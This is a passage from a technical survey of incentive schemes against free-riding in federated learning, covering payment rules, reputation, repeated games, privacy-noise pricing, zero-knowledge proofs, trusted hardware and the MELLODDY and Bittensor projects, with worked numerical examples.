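With contracts, the server publishes a menu of deals, such as a small payment for 1,000 records and a larger one for 10,000, and each participant picks the one it prefers. To write the menu, the server must know which costs participants might have and how common each is, as in Karimireddy and colleagues' two-deal rule. If it guesses badly, it may pay too much or attract too few participants.

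In an auction, participants name their prices, so the server needs to know much less in advance. Suppose it wants data from two of five hospitals, which ask for 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9. It buys from the two cheapest and pays each of them 6, the lowest price it rejected. The hospital that asked for 4 would gain nothing by asking for 5, since it would still receive 6, and it would lose the sale if it asked for 7. Its best strategy is therefore to bid honestly. But the server still has to check that the winners deliver, and it turns the other three hospitals away. With FACT, by contrast, any willing participant can join, which Bornstein and colleagues present as an advantage.

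### Sharing the cost of the data

Murhekar, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentives in Federated Learning*, use payments to improve the participants' own welfare. Anyone who spends more than the others' average on data receives a subsidy, and anyone who spends less pays a tax. The payment to participant $i$ is

$$p_i = \beta\left(c_i s_i - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} c_j s_j\right)$$

where $s_i$ is the number of records it contributes, $c_i$ is its cost per record and $n$ is the number of participants. The payments always add up to zero, so the server needs no budget.

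If all participants have the same cost per record, the right value of $\beta$ is $1 - 1/n$. The rule then divides the cost of all the data equally, whoever collects it. In the earlier example, ten participants with a cost of 0.000001 per record would collect 10,000 records in total if they shared a model without payments. With $\beta = 0.9$, a participant bears a tenth of the cost of each record it collects, so the group collects 46,400, the best total for its members.

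If each participant contributes 4,640 records and one of them stops contributing, that participant saves 0.00464 in costs but pays a tax of 0.00418 and loses 0.00050 in accuracy, which leaves it very slightly worse off. No money changes hands if everyone contributes equally.

Murhekar and colleagues prove that the rule also maximizes welfare when costs differ, provided that everyone contributes some records in equilibrium. The condition fails in one of their examples, where two participants each get a benefit of $8 - 1/n$ from $n$ total units of data, and a unit costs the first 5 and the second 4. Without payments, the second participant supplies 0.5 units, and their utilities are 6 and 4. Under the rule, with $\beta$ equal to 4/9 by the paper's formula, the second supplies 0.67 units, and the first contributes no data but pays the second 1.19. Their utilities become 5.32 and 5.02. Even without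 the guarantee, the total rises from 10 to 10.34, within 0.01 of the best possible.

The server can calculate $\beta$ only if it knows everyone's costs, and a participant can raise its subsidy by exaggerating its cost. Murhekar and colleagues argue that costs are often public, for example when participants label images from a public dataset. In their experiments, payments raised total welfare by 2% on handwritten digits and 4% on small photographs, compared with letting participants choose their contributions without payments.

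Procaccia and colleagues propose a simpler rule that pays each participant exactly what its records cost. Contributing then costs nothing, and participants can't gain by misreporting. They prove that no other payment rule based only on contributions has this property in their model. But the payments add up to the full cost of the data, so someone has to fund them.

### Paying for quality

A payment per record encourages participants to send whatever is cheapest to collect. Pang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents*, instead reward participants for making their data more balanced. They measure how far a participant's mix of labels is from a reference mix:

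$$\delta_k = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i}\left|p_k(i) - p_{\text{ref}}(i)\right|$$

Here $p_k(i)$ is the share of participant $k$'s records that have label $i$, and $p_{\text{ref}}(i)$ is the share in the reference mix. If the reference contains ten labels in equal numbers, a participant with only one label has a $\delta$ of 0.9.

The server holds a reference dataset and compares each participant's model with that of a randomly chosen peer. The smaller the possible gap between their errors, the higher the payment, which increases with

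$$\frac{Q}{\Phi\,(\delta_k^2 + \delta_{k'}^2) + \Upsilon}$$

where $k'$ is the peer, $Q$ is set by the server, and $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ depend on the training method. Each participant chooses how much effort to put into collecting the labels it lacks. Picking the peer at random makes it harder for participants to coordinate their answers.

The formula is symmetric between the participant and its peer, so a diligent participant loses money if it draws a peer with unbalanced data. The fraction falls by 54% when either one's $\delta$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, using the smallest values of $\Phi$ and $\Upsilon$ that Pang and colleagues calculated (300 and 200). A free-rider that sent back the received model could also do well late in training, because its error on the reference data would be close to an honest peer's.

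Pang and colleagues prove that under some conditions there is an equilibrium in which no participant gains by changing its effort alone. If collecting data costs too much, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody takes part. In their simulations, a participant earned most at the calculated level of effort, but the simulations relied on an assumed formula for how effort improves the mix of data.

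A server without reference data could use the method in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026). It scores participants by how their answers agree with one another and makes honesty the best strategy if most participants are honest and each answer is a choice from fixed categories. The researchers tested it on language models and circuit board inspection.

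### Charging for each download

Free-riding is easier in asynchronous training, where participants fetch the model and return updates at different times, because a missing update is harder to notice. *OPTION* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes participants pay for each new version of the model with credits they earn by contributing.

The scheme has three main rules:

- The download fee must be at least the estimated cost of producing the same improvement by training, so that buying the model is never a cheap substitute for contributing.
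- A participant that contributes must not lose by it, so the reward has to cover the download fee and the cost of training and uploading.
- Rewards minus fees must stay within a fixed budget for the whole project.

For example, if the server charges 30 for a download, and training and uploading cost a participant 50, the server has to pay at least 80 for a successful update, of which it gets 30 back. The server adjusts the prices every round because connections and costs change. It estimates the cost of an improvement from the rise in test accuracy, so participants don't need to reveal their costs.

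Pan and colleagues compared OPTION with three other methods in a simulation of 80 participants. OPTION produced at least 23.97% more valid updates than the others. Its accuracy, averaged over the participants' copies of the model, was at least 3.01% higher in relative terms. On handwritten digits, OPTION reached 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.7% for the best of the other methods. The gain was larger on small photographs, where accuracy was 81.7% compared with 73.3%.

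The experiments measured how many participants didn't upload and how far prices strayed from the rules. No participants uploaded fake updates, so the results show that the prices encourage uploading but not that the uploads would be genuine.

### Reputation

A server that sees the same participants many times can base rewards on their past behaviour. In *MURIM* (Madabushi, Wasif and Cho, 2025), the server makes two checks each round. It compares each participant's speed with the computing power that participant claims, and it looks for contributions so far from the rest that the participant may have added more privacy noise than agreed. Each check gives 1 for a pass, 0.5 for a doubtful result and 0 for a failure. The server multiplies the two results, so failing either check gives 0. It accumulates this evidence over the rounds, pays more to participants with better records, and drops those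 below a threshold.

Madabushi and colleagues tested this with 100 participants, of whom ten lied:

| Data | Threshold | Liars that remained | Honest participants dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, iid | 0.10 to 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| Digits, non-iid | 0.07 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Digits, non-iid | 0.10 | 0 | 3.8 |
| Income records, non-iid | 0.10 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Income records, non-iid | 0.30 | 0 | 10.0 |

With non-iid data, the server could not remove every liar without also dropping some honest participants. On the income records, with a threshold of 0.30, it dropped as many honest participants as liars.

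These liars misreported their computing power or privacy noise, so the test provides little evidence about free-riders. Part of the reward depends on how closely an update's direction matches the group's, so a free-rider that repeats the last change in the shared model would probably earn some of that part.

A reputation also matters only to a participant that can't shed it. A phone's owner can register again as a new user, but a hospital can't easily take on a new identity.

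### When the same participants meet again

Many cross-silo groups retrain their model regularly as new data arrive, so a participant that cheats in one round may lose the others' cooperation in later ones. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Chen, 2021) studies this as a repeated game in which each round is a complete training project lasting, say, a week for hospitals or a month for banks.

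They first model a single project, in which participants differ in how much they value accuracy relative to the cost of computing. Those who value it most relative to that cost use all their data, at most one participant uses part of its data, and the rest free-ride. In the main setting, with 100 participants that have 10,000 records each, the formula gives 50 full contributors, one that uses about half its data, and 49 free-riders. With 200 participants, 137 free-ride.

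In the repeated game, the participants agree that most of the free-riders will contribute. The agreed amounts leave everyone better off than in the single project. If anyone breaks the agreement, all participants permanently return to their single-project choices.

Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor $\delta$, which is the value a participant places on the next round relative to this one. (It is unrelated to Pang and colleagues' $\delta$.) The participant keeps to the agreement if

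$$\delta \ge \frac{F_{\text{coop}} - F_{\text{cheat}}}{F_{\text{punish}} - F_{\text{cheat}}}$$

where each $F$ is its cost per round when it cooperates, when it cheats while others cooperate, and after cooperation has collapsed. Suppose these costs are 5, 2 and 6. Cheating saves 3 once and then costs 1 in every later round. The threshold is $3/4$, so the participant is deterred only if it values the next round at 0.75 or more of this one. At 0.9, the later losses are worth 9 today, three times what it saves. At 0.5, they are worth only 1.

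The factor must also account for the chance that the project ends. If a participant values next month at 0.95 of this month and the project has a 20% chance of ending each month, the effective factor is 0.76, which is just enough to deter cheating. At 25%, the factor falls to 0.71 and the participant cheats.

Zhang and colleagues simulated the agreement with a factor of 0.8. With 200 participants, the number of free-riders fell from 137 to one. In a group of 181, the amount of data rose by 82%. They also simulated a contract scheme from earlier work, under which only 20% of participants took part.

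#### Mistakes and imperfect detection

These results assume that the server can verify how much data each participant used. If the server detects a given act of cheating only half the time, the threshold in the example rises from 0.75 to 0.86.

False alarms may be an even greater problem, because the punishment is so severe. If the server has a 1% chance per round of wrongly accusing each of ten honest participants, cooperation has about a 10% chance of collapsing each round and would last only about ten rounds on average. A temporary suspension would do less damage but also deter less.

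The punishment also hurts the participants that kept to the agreement, since they lose the better model. They would have good reason to forgive the cheat and start again, and a participant that expects forgiveness is less deterred from cheating. A group could exclude only the cheat, but the others would then lose the cheat's data.

*Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory* (2026) criticizes earlier reward and punishment schemes for assuming that participants are perfectly rational and can observe everything. It models networks without a server, in which participants adjust their behaviour based on the results they see.

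#### The last round

Zhang and colleagues model a game that never ends. If everyone knew that the tenth round was the last, there would be no later round in which to punish free-riding, so participants with a reason to free-ride would do so. They would then have no future cooperation to protect in the ninth round, so they would free-ride in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

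A project that trains one model and releases it has the same problem, because a participant that already holds the final model loses nothing if the others refuse to work with it again. The threat of exclusion weakens even before the last round, since the shared model is often nearly finished well before then. *On the Effect of Defections in Federated Learning* (2023) studies participants that leave as soon as they have a satisfactory model. Their departure removes their data from training and can leave the model performing badly for some of the remaining participants. Averaging the updates is not enough to prevent this.

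The group can keep its threat effective until the end by holding something participants still want. If the model needs regular retraining, this can be the next version. The group can also offer only predictions instead of releasing the weights, or take a deposit from each participant and return it at the end unless the participant is caught cheating. In the example, where cheating saves 3, a deposit of 3 deters cheating in the last round if the server always detects it. If the server detects it half the time, the deposit has to be 6.

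### Who pays

According to Zhang and colleagues, the server usually pays participants in cross-device training because it wants the model. In cross-silo training, the participants usually start the project and pay the server to combine their updates. Any reward for contributing in a cross-silo group therefore has to come from other participants or from outside.

Customers are one outside source of money. *Social Welfare Maximization for Federated Learning with Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which organizations get the model either by helping to train it or by buying it. An organization with no useful data can then be a paying customer instead of a free-rider, and the scheme uses its money to reward those that do the training. On a hardware prototype, this raised total welfare by up to 149% compared with existing schemes, without any extra budget for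 incentives. A later version, *Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Non-Monotonic Network Effects* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), allows for customers that need different levels of accuracy. It raised welfare by up to 352% and cut extra incentive costs by 93%.

Selling the model doesn't suit every group. Competing banks that train a fraud detector together may not want to sell it to another bank, and hospitals may lack permission to sell a model trained on patients' records.

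### Who enforces the rules

If the server keeps the penalties it collects, it profits from finding participants guilty. Murhekar and colleagues' rule avoids this by returning all the money to the participants. In FACT, the participants have to trust the server.

*SettleFL* (2026) settles rewards on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. The server or a participant loses money if the others prove that it broke the rules. The first proven offence triggers the penalties and final payments. The paper shows that honesty is an equilibrium under these rules if everyone is rational. A blockchain can enforce an agreed payment, but someone still has to judge whether an update deserved it.

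*Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents* (2026) proposes direct payments between pairs of participants, with no server, that remove the incentive to exaggerate updates. The paper also argues that free-riding never benefits a participant, because contributing less gets it a worse model. This argument leaves out what the free-rider saves, which can be worth much more to it than the accuracy it loses.

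### Whether fees drive participants away

Penalties can fall on participants that have no more data to contribute. In the FACT example, a clinic with only 50 records would be penalized 0.0127 for a shortfall it can't avoid. Its total loss would still be lower than if it trained alone (0.0187 instead of 0.025). But once the server adds the fee and the competition, the clinic is no better off than training alone unless it wins a prize.

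FACT is individually rational only because the calculation leaves out the cost of joining, such as staff time. A participant that loses the competition bears this cost and gains nothing from the collaboration.

Losing a few participants can lead others to leave. In the earlier example based on Kim and colleagues' model, a group of ten hospitals recovers if three miss a round. Suppose a fee makes taking part less attractive, so that every hospital except the two most willing needs one more contributor than before to make taking part worthwhile. All ten will still contribute if nothing goes wrong. But if three miss a round, the number of contributors falls from seven to six, then to four, then to two.

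## Can contributions be checked when updates are hidden for privacy?

Hidden contributions can be checked only in part. With cryptography or secure hardware, a server can check how large a hidden update is, how accurate the resulting model is, or which program produced the update, but not whether the records behind it are real. Other schemes leave updates visible and penalize participants for adding privacy noise, but most rely on participants to report their noise honestly.

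### How privacy defeats detection

The detectors described earlier compare individual updates, but secure aggregation gives the server only their sum. If clinic C returns the model unchanged in the first round, the server receives a total of 1.9 and cannot determine that the honest total would have been 2.7, or which clinic caused the difference.

Running the same detectors on encrypted updates is possible but takes a lot of computation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos et al., 2026) explains that most detectors sort or compare numbers, and that the steps a program takes to do this can reveal something about the data. An encrypted version therefore has to do the worst-case amount of work every time.

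Privacy noise causes a different problem, because it can swamp the signal that a detector looks for. The standard formula for differential privacy adds noise with a standard deviation of $cS/\varepsilon$ to every value. $S$ is the most that one record can change the update, and $c$ is about 4.8 if the guarantee may fail with a probability of one in 100,000. Suppose a model has a million weights and $\varepsilon$ is about 1. Two honest participants would send identical updates without noise, and each record can change an update by at most $1/n$ of its length, where $n$ is the number of records:

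| Records each trained on | Length of the noise compared with the update | Similarity of the two noisy updates |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 48 | 0.0004 |

Similarity is 1 for updates that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Two free-riders that send pure noise would typically score within 0.002 of zero, so the server can't distinguish them from the honest participants in the last row. Over 50 rounds, the noise has to be about seven times as large to give the same overall protection, which lowers the similarity in the middle row to 0.0009, also within the range for pure noise. Small hospitals are the hardest to check because they need the most noise.

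### What the sums reveal

If different participants join in different rounds, the server can learn something about each one's contribution from the summed updates alone. Suppose A and B together improve the model by 5 points, A and C by 3, and B and C by 2. If the improvements add up, A contributes 3, B contributes 2 and C contributes nothing.

In real training, improvements shrink over time and vary by chance, so *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) scores participants with rough rules. Everyone who took part in a round gains a point if the model improved more than in the round before, and loses a point if it improved less than in the round after. They also lose a point if the model got worse. Over 100 rounds, participants with worse data tend to end up with lower scores.

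The method detected free-riders only weakly. With 25 participants, five of whom joined each round, a single free-rider that sent no change finished between 0.0 and 6.6 points behind the honest average, depending on the images and the network type. With two free-riders, the pair finished slightly ahead of the honest participants in one of the four tests. All the tests used iid data.

The rules also give no information if everyone joins every round, as organisations often do. Pejó and colleagues regard the scores as both a tool and a privacy leak, since a hospital may not want others to know that its data are poor. Adding enough noise to hide each participant's whole contribution would stop the leak, but the server could then no longer score participants.

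### A price on noise

Hong and Duan (2023), in *Regulating Clients' Noise Adding in Federated Learning without Verification*, let the server see the noisy updates but assume that it cannot tell how much of each one is noise. Participant $i$ chooses its noise $\sigma_i$ to minimize the cost

$$J_i = (1-\alpha_i)\,L(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_N) + \alpha_i\,\frac{cS}{\sigma_i}$$

The sensitivity $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, says how much the participant cares about privacy. $L$ is a bound on the shared model's error, which depends on everyone's noise, and the last fraction is the participant's privacy loss, $\varepsilon$. The server gives noisier updates less weight, and $L$ then rises roughly in proportion to

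$$\Delta = \left(\sum_j \frac{1}{\sigma_j^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

As in the earlier example of ten participants, each gains by adding more noise than is good for the group. Hong and Duan prove that the participants' total cost can be any number of times higher than the lowest possible.

The simplest case shows why. If all $N$ participants have the same sensitivity and $L$ is exactly proportional to $\Delta$, each adds $\sqrt{N}$ times as much noise as would be best for the group:

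| Participants | Noise compared with the best level | Cost compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 times | 1.25 times |
| 10 | 3.2 times | 1.74 times |
| 100 | 10 times | 5.05 times |

The cost ratio is $(\sqrt{N} + 1/\sqrt{N})/2$, which grows without limit as more participants join.

#### Why the charge works

Hong and Duan's server charges each participant

$$P_i = \beta_i\left(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_j w_j\right)^2 - q$$

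where $w_i$ is the participant's noisy update. The charge is similar to the one that Dorner and colleagues use against competitors that spoil the shared model. The refund $q$ returns the money, so that payments balance on average.

The average is itself noisy, so it is a poor guide to the right answer, but it doesn't need to be a good one. If updates differ only because of noise, the expected squared distance is

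$$\left(\frac{N-1}{N}\right)^2\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\sigma_j^2$$

The second term is the same whatever the participant does, so only the first affects its choice. The first term rises with the square of the participant's own noise, so on average the participant pays for that noise even though the server never measures it.

The server sets $\beta_i$ so that the best choice for each participant is also the best for the group. Take ten identical participants and choose units in which the best noise level is 1, and the model's error and the privacy loss then cost 1 each. The formula gives a $\beta_i$ of 0.56. If nine participants add noise of 1, the tenth faces these costs:

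| Noise it adds | Model error | Privacy loss | Charge minus refund | Total cost | Total cost without the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 2.00 | −0.34 | 2.54 | 2.88 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | **2.00** | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.04 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 2.89 | 1.54 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 3.60 | 4.98 | 1.38 |

Without the charge, the participant would add much more noise. With it, a noise level of 1 is best.

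To set $\beta_i$, the server needs the participants' sensitivities. If it doesn't have them, Hong and Duan have participants report them and add a reward that makes honest reporting the best strategy. They work out the scheme for two possible levels of sensitivity. In simulations with 100 participants, it cut the total cost most when the two levels were equally common.

#### Participants with unusual data

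The expected-distance formula accounts only for noise. If the data are non-iid, honest updates also differ because the records differ, and the server charges for that too. In the first round of the three clinics' example, the clinics send back weights of 2.0, 2.5 and 5.0. Even without noise, the squared distances from their plain average are 1.4, 0.4 and 3.4, so clinic C pays 65% of the charges. If each clinic gets back an equal share of the money, clinic C loses money and the other two gain.

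The charge also gives clinic C a reason to free-ride. If, in the second round, it repeats the last change instead of training, its squared distance falls from 3.4 to 0.75, which cuts its charge by 78%. A participant that could guess the average exactly would be charged nothing. The scheme discourages excessive noise among participants with similar data, but it can reward those that stop training. It also doesn't work with ordinary secure aggregation, since the server needs each noisy update to measure its distance from the average.

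### Rewards that fall as privacy rises

*Incentives in Private Collaborative Machine Learning* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scheme in which participants choose their own level of privacy protection, and those who choose more protection get a worse model. Each participant sends a noisy summary of its data, which the server values by how much it changes the probability distribution over the model's weights. The paper proves that adding more noise lowers this value on average.

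Suppose the model is a single average. The records vary around it with a standard deviation of 1, and the server's initial guess is uncertain by the same amount. A participant with 100 records sends their average plus noise:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise-free records that would be as useful | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.31 |
| 0.1 | 50 | 1.97 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 |

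The server then calculates Shapley values and sets rewards with the exponent $\rho$ described earlier. To make a weaker model, it gives everyone's data less influence. In tests, this method produced better predictions than adding more noise.

The tests had three participants and used artificial data, Californian house prices and diabetes records. Two participants kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, while the third tried values from 0.004 to 12.5. The third participant's reward rose as it weakened its privacy protection, until it received the full model.

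A participant that needs strong privacy may still do better alone. Suppose two participants have 100 records each, and only the second adds noise, with a standard deviation of 0.3. With the $\rho$ of 0.2 that Sim and colleagues used, the second gets a model worth 1.92. It could have trained a model worth 2.31 on its own data without noise, if it kept that model to itself. The scheme guarantees only that the reward beats the model the participant could train on its own noisy summary, and that model is worth 1.20 here.

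The server also relies on each participant to declare how much noise it added. If the second participant declared none, the server would treat its summary as a noise-free summary of 100 records and reward it accordingly. Sim and colleagues leave this problem to contracts and trusted platforms.

#### Tokens

*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025) describes a scheme in which participants buy each new version of the model with tokens. A participant earns more tokens by declaring a higher $\varepsilon$, which means less noise. Tokens soon expire, and participants are not allowed to keep training on an old copy.

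Suppose each round's model costs 10 tokens, and a participant who uses the server's chosen $\varepsilon$ earns exactly 10 tokens a round. A participant who chooses a lower $\varepsilon$ can't afford the next model and drops out, while one who chooses a higher $\varepsilon$ gives up extra privacy without any benefit. Pagoti and colleagues prove that every participant who stays chooses the server's level, even though the server doesn't know anyone's privacy costs.

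Participants stay only while each improvement in the model is worth more to them than the privacy they lose, and the improvements shrink over time. In tests with three participants and handwritten digits, participants stayed to the end when $\varepsilon$ was 15, but left around round 42 when it was 17 and around round 10 when it was 25. The exact rounds depend on the formulas the researchers chose for the value of improvements and of lost privacy. Even an $\varepsilon$ of 15 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of more than three million, so the formal privacy guarantee is very weak.

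Pagoti and colleagues argue that participants won't lie about $\varepsilon$ because extra noise would degrade a model they want. But their proof assumes that the value of the model doesn't change if one participant reduces its noise. If one participant has so little effect on the model, the harm from its extra noise is probably also too small to deter it from lying.

#### Buying privacy from the most willing

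In *JSAM* (Xu, Zhang and Huang, 2026), the server pays participants for their privacy loss. Participants report how sensitive they are to losing privacy, and the payments make honest reports their best strategy. The server has to pay extra to get honest reports. If sensitivities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the server has to plan as if each participant's privacy cost twice as much as it does.

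Xu and colleagues prove that the server should exclude the most sensitive participants, select most of the others equally often, and select the least sensitive one more often than anyone else. In one simulation, 41 of 100 participants took part, and by the paper's formula the least sensitive one would supply about 60% of the updates. If its data were unusual, the shared model would mostly fit that one participant's data.

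In tests on images, *JSAM* raised accuracy by up to 15% over methods that select everyone equally when the server's budget was small. With a large budget, the advantage mostly disappeared. On iid photographs, accuracy was 77.4% with *JSAM* and 77.5% with equal selection.

The payments make participants honest about their preferences, but a participant can still take the money and add more noise than it agreed to. Xu and colleagues mention ReFL, a reputation system that other researchers designed to find such participants.

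### Proofs about hidden updates

A zero-knowledge proof lets a participant convince a checker that a statement about secret numbers is true without revealing the numbers. The participant first publishes a commitment, which fixes the numbers without showing them. It can then prove, for example, that the committed update's length is below a limit.

*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) combines a check on update size with secure aggregation. Each participant encrypts its update with a key much shorter than the update. The server adds up the encrypted updates, then adds up the keys in a second, smaller secure aggregation. The total key decrypts only the total update. Each participant proves that it followed these steps and that its update is within the size limit, and the server excludes those whose proofs fail.

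With 1,000 participants, *Armadillo* needs three rounds of messages per aggregation, compared with 9 to 13 for the best earlier system with the same protection. Each participant does about 1.6 times as much computing, but the server does less, and the sum is ready up to 8.9 times faster. An older system, EIFFeL, can enforce any kind of check, but each participant's work grows with the square of the group's size, so going from 10 participants to 1,000 multiplies that work by 10,000.

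A size limit stops a saboteur from sending a huge update, and a participant from adding an enormous amount of noise, but it doesn't stop a free-rider. Returning the model unchanged is the same as sending an update of length zero, which is within any limit. Ma and colleagues promise only to restrict a cheat to misreporting its input within the permitted range.

#### Proving accuracy

*SLVR* (2025) checks whether a hidden update is useful by having several parties compute on pieces of the data, so that none of them sees the whole. They first compare each update's size with the group's median. They then test the participant's model on other participants' private test records and score it by its change in accuracy from the previous shared model. This is a version of the PASS audits that works on hidden updates. An unchanged model scores exactly zero, but late in training, honest updates also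 score close to zero. Participants with unusual data, like clinic C, may score below zero.

Participants can also prove their models' accuracy themselves. In *Zero-Knowledge Federated Learning* (2025), a participant proves how well its model performs, and the server asks for the model only if the result is good enough. With the paper's proof system, checking a proof takes the same time regardless of the model's size. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025) has participants commit to their models, then prove the models' accuracy on test data.

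A free-rider can pass these proofs because it already holds a good model. After 20 rounds, it can add a little noise to the shared model it has just received and truthfully prove that the result is accurate. To prevent this, the server would have to demand an improvement over the shared model, and then it faces the same difficulty as *SLVR*. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) is even weaker for this purpose, because participants prove that the shared model's loss on their own data is below a threshold, and a dishonest participant could choose the data.

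#### Proving that training took place

A proof of the training itself would stop participants from making up updates, but it would cover far more calculation than a proof of testing. If learning from a record takes three times as much calculation as testing the model on it, one pass over 10,000 training records takes about 300 times as much as testing on 100 records. A participant would have to prove every step of that training in every round.

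In *FedPoP* (2025), participants in a round jointly sign the shared model, and each can later prove to a service provider that it took part, without revealing its identity. This adds 0.97 seconds to secure aggregation, and each proof takes 0.06 seconds. The proof is much weaker than a check of the update itself, because a free-rider that sent a made-up update also took part and gets the same proof.

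#### Proofs by the server

Proofs can also protect participants from a server that leaves out honest updates. In Lesaignoux and colleagues' method, the server excludes updates that point in an unusual direction, averages the rest, and proves to everyone that it followed the published rule. The proofs don't reveal which updates it excluded or how many, so a cheat can't use them to adjust its next fake update. Under attack, the method lost less than 4% accuracy on average, and creating and checking the proofs took minutes. But the server sees every update, so participants have to trust it with their privacy.

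### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. They can also produce a signed statement of which program is running.

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google now uses this hardware to train models for its Gboard keyboard. Phones no longer train the models. Each phone encrypts its training data and attaches a policy listing the programs allowed to use the data. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, gives the decryption keys only to those programs. Google publishes the programs in a public log, so outsiders can check how they add noise.

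| | Earlier system | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Phones whose data the Japanese model used | 8.5 million | 17.8 million |
| Time to train the English model | 2 months | 3 weeks |
| Privacy loss of the English model (zCDP, lower is better) | 0.641 | 0.215 |

In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, people typed as quickly with the new English model as with the old one. The largest model so far has ten million weights, which is small by current standards.

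In this design, participants cannot fake an update because the server does the training. A modified phone could still upload invented text. The guarantees that Daly and colleagues describe cover what the server does with the data, not whether the data are genuine.

Trusted hardware could also resolve much of the conflict between privacy and checking. A program in the sealed area can read every participant's data, so it could look for duplicates, test each contribution and release only a score. The score would still reveal some information, so it might need added noise. If outsiders can read the program, free-riders can study its checks too, although Google's system can keep some of the processing applied to each user's data secret.

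Participants can also use the hardware. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, in which the server confirms what code ran on each participant's computer before it accepts the update. Such a check, which the token scheme and *JSAM* lack, would catch a participant that skipped training or added more noise than it declared.

The hardware has known security weaknesses and is difficult to use properly. For example, if a dishonest operator could rerun a round, it could average several noisy results to reduce the noise. Google's key service prevents this by recording what the system has released. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2026) points out that the need to keep such records makes it harder to guard against a dishonest server, especially when participants drop out or cheat.

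### Genuine training on worthless data

The table shows how three kinds of check would treat a participant midway through training. The proof of accuracy requires a set level of accuracy rather than an improvement, and the trusted hardware is in the participant's own computer.

| What the participant does | Size limit | Proof of accuracy | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the model unchanged | Passes | Passes | Caught |
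| Repeats the last change in the shared model | Passes | Usually passes | Caught |
| Adds much more noise than agreed | Caught if the update is too long | Probably caught | Caught |
| Trains on 100 of its 20,000 records | Passes | Usually passes | Passes |
| Trains on a copy of another participant's records | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Trains on invented records | Passes | Depends on the records | Passes |

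Even the strongest check misses the last three, because a program can confirm only what it did with the records it received.

Catching these cases requires some link between the records and the world outside the computer. Sim and colleagues suggest X-Road, a data-exchange system in which a participant uploads its database and the server queries it directly. The participant uses the same database for its own work, so it has good reason to keep the records accurate, but it would still have to upload all of them.

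## Does free-riding happen in real projects, and how do they guard against it?

Free-riding happens in open networks that pay strangers to train models. The operators of Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays for AI work, have seen people earn money by copying others. There is much less evidence of free-riding in consortia of organisations. The drug-discovery project MELLODDY reported none, but its design would have hidden most free-riding.

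### Ten drug companies and one model

MELLODDY was a three-year European project in which ten pharmaceutical companies trained models to predict how molecules behave in laboratory tests. The companies brought about 100 million measurements from 40,000 tests, plus about 2 billion from auxiliary tests (Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues, 2022, *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*). They treat these data as trade secrets and would not have pooled them.

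All ten companies trained the lower layers of the model, called the trunk, together under secure aggregation, and each received the same trunk. Each company also trained its own private top layer, called the head. The head turns the trunk's output into predictions for that company's tests, so the trunk is little use to a company with no test data of its own. A company could still have withheld its most sensitive data from the joint training, then used that data to train a head on the finished trunk.

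The platform also allowed for a shared head covering tests that several companies buy from the same outside laboratories. Only companies that contributed to this head would receive it, an exclusion that ordinary federated averaging lacks.

An outside firm audited the consortium's platform, and at least three companies had to review any later change to the code. Everyone prepared data with the same program and a jointly approved manual. No company could skip a round unnoticed, because all ten had to take part in every training step. The consortium required this because, if one company dropped out, the others could have compared the trunk before and after and worked out whose data was missing.

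None of these controls shows how much of its data a company used. Oldenhof and colleagues discuss contribution scores, but only as something a consortium might need if it sold the model. They assume that every company follows the protocol, because manipulating the training data can hurt the manipulator's accuracy more than anyone else's. That argument comes from the film-recommendation game described earlier, and it is more convincing for spoiled data than for missing data, because a company that leaves out a tenth of its records still gets a good trunk.

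The gains were also small. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports scores of 0.6 to 0.8 for the companies' own classification models, where 1 is perfect. Joint training typically closed 4% of the gap to a perfect score, which would move a model from 0.70 to 0.712. All ten companies benefited, but a free-rider would have gained only a slightly better model.

*Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes Eli Lilly's TuneLab platform, where other companies can use some of Lilly's models and in return let Lilly train those models on their data. Companies therefore have to contribute data to take part, but someone still has to check that the data are useful.

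Free-riding is also hard to detect in hospital networks, because a hospital that prepares only a few of its records still sends genuine updates. Evidence would have to come from audits of the hospitals' records or interviews with their staff.

### Paying strangers to train a model

Bittensor consists of separate markets called subnets, each of which pays for one kind of AI work in the network's currency, TAO. Participants do the work and validators score it. Validators also stake TAO, which they can lose if they behave dishonestly.

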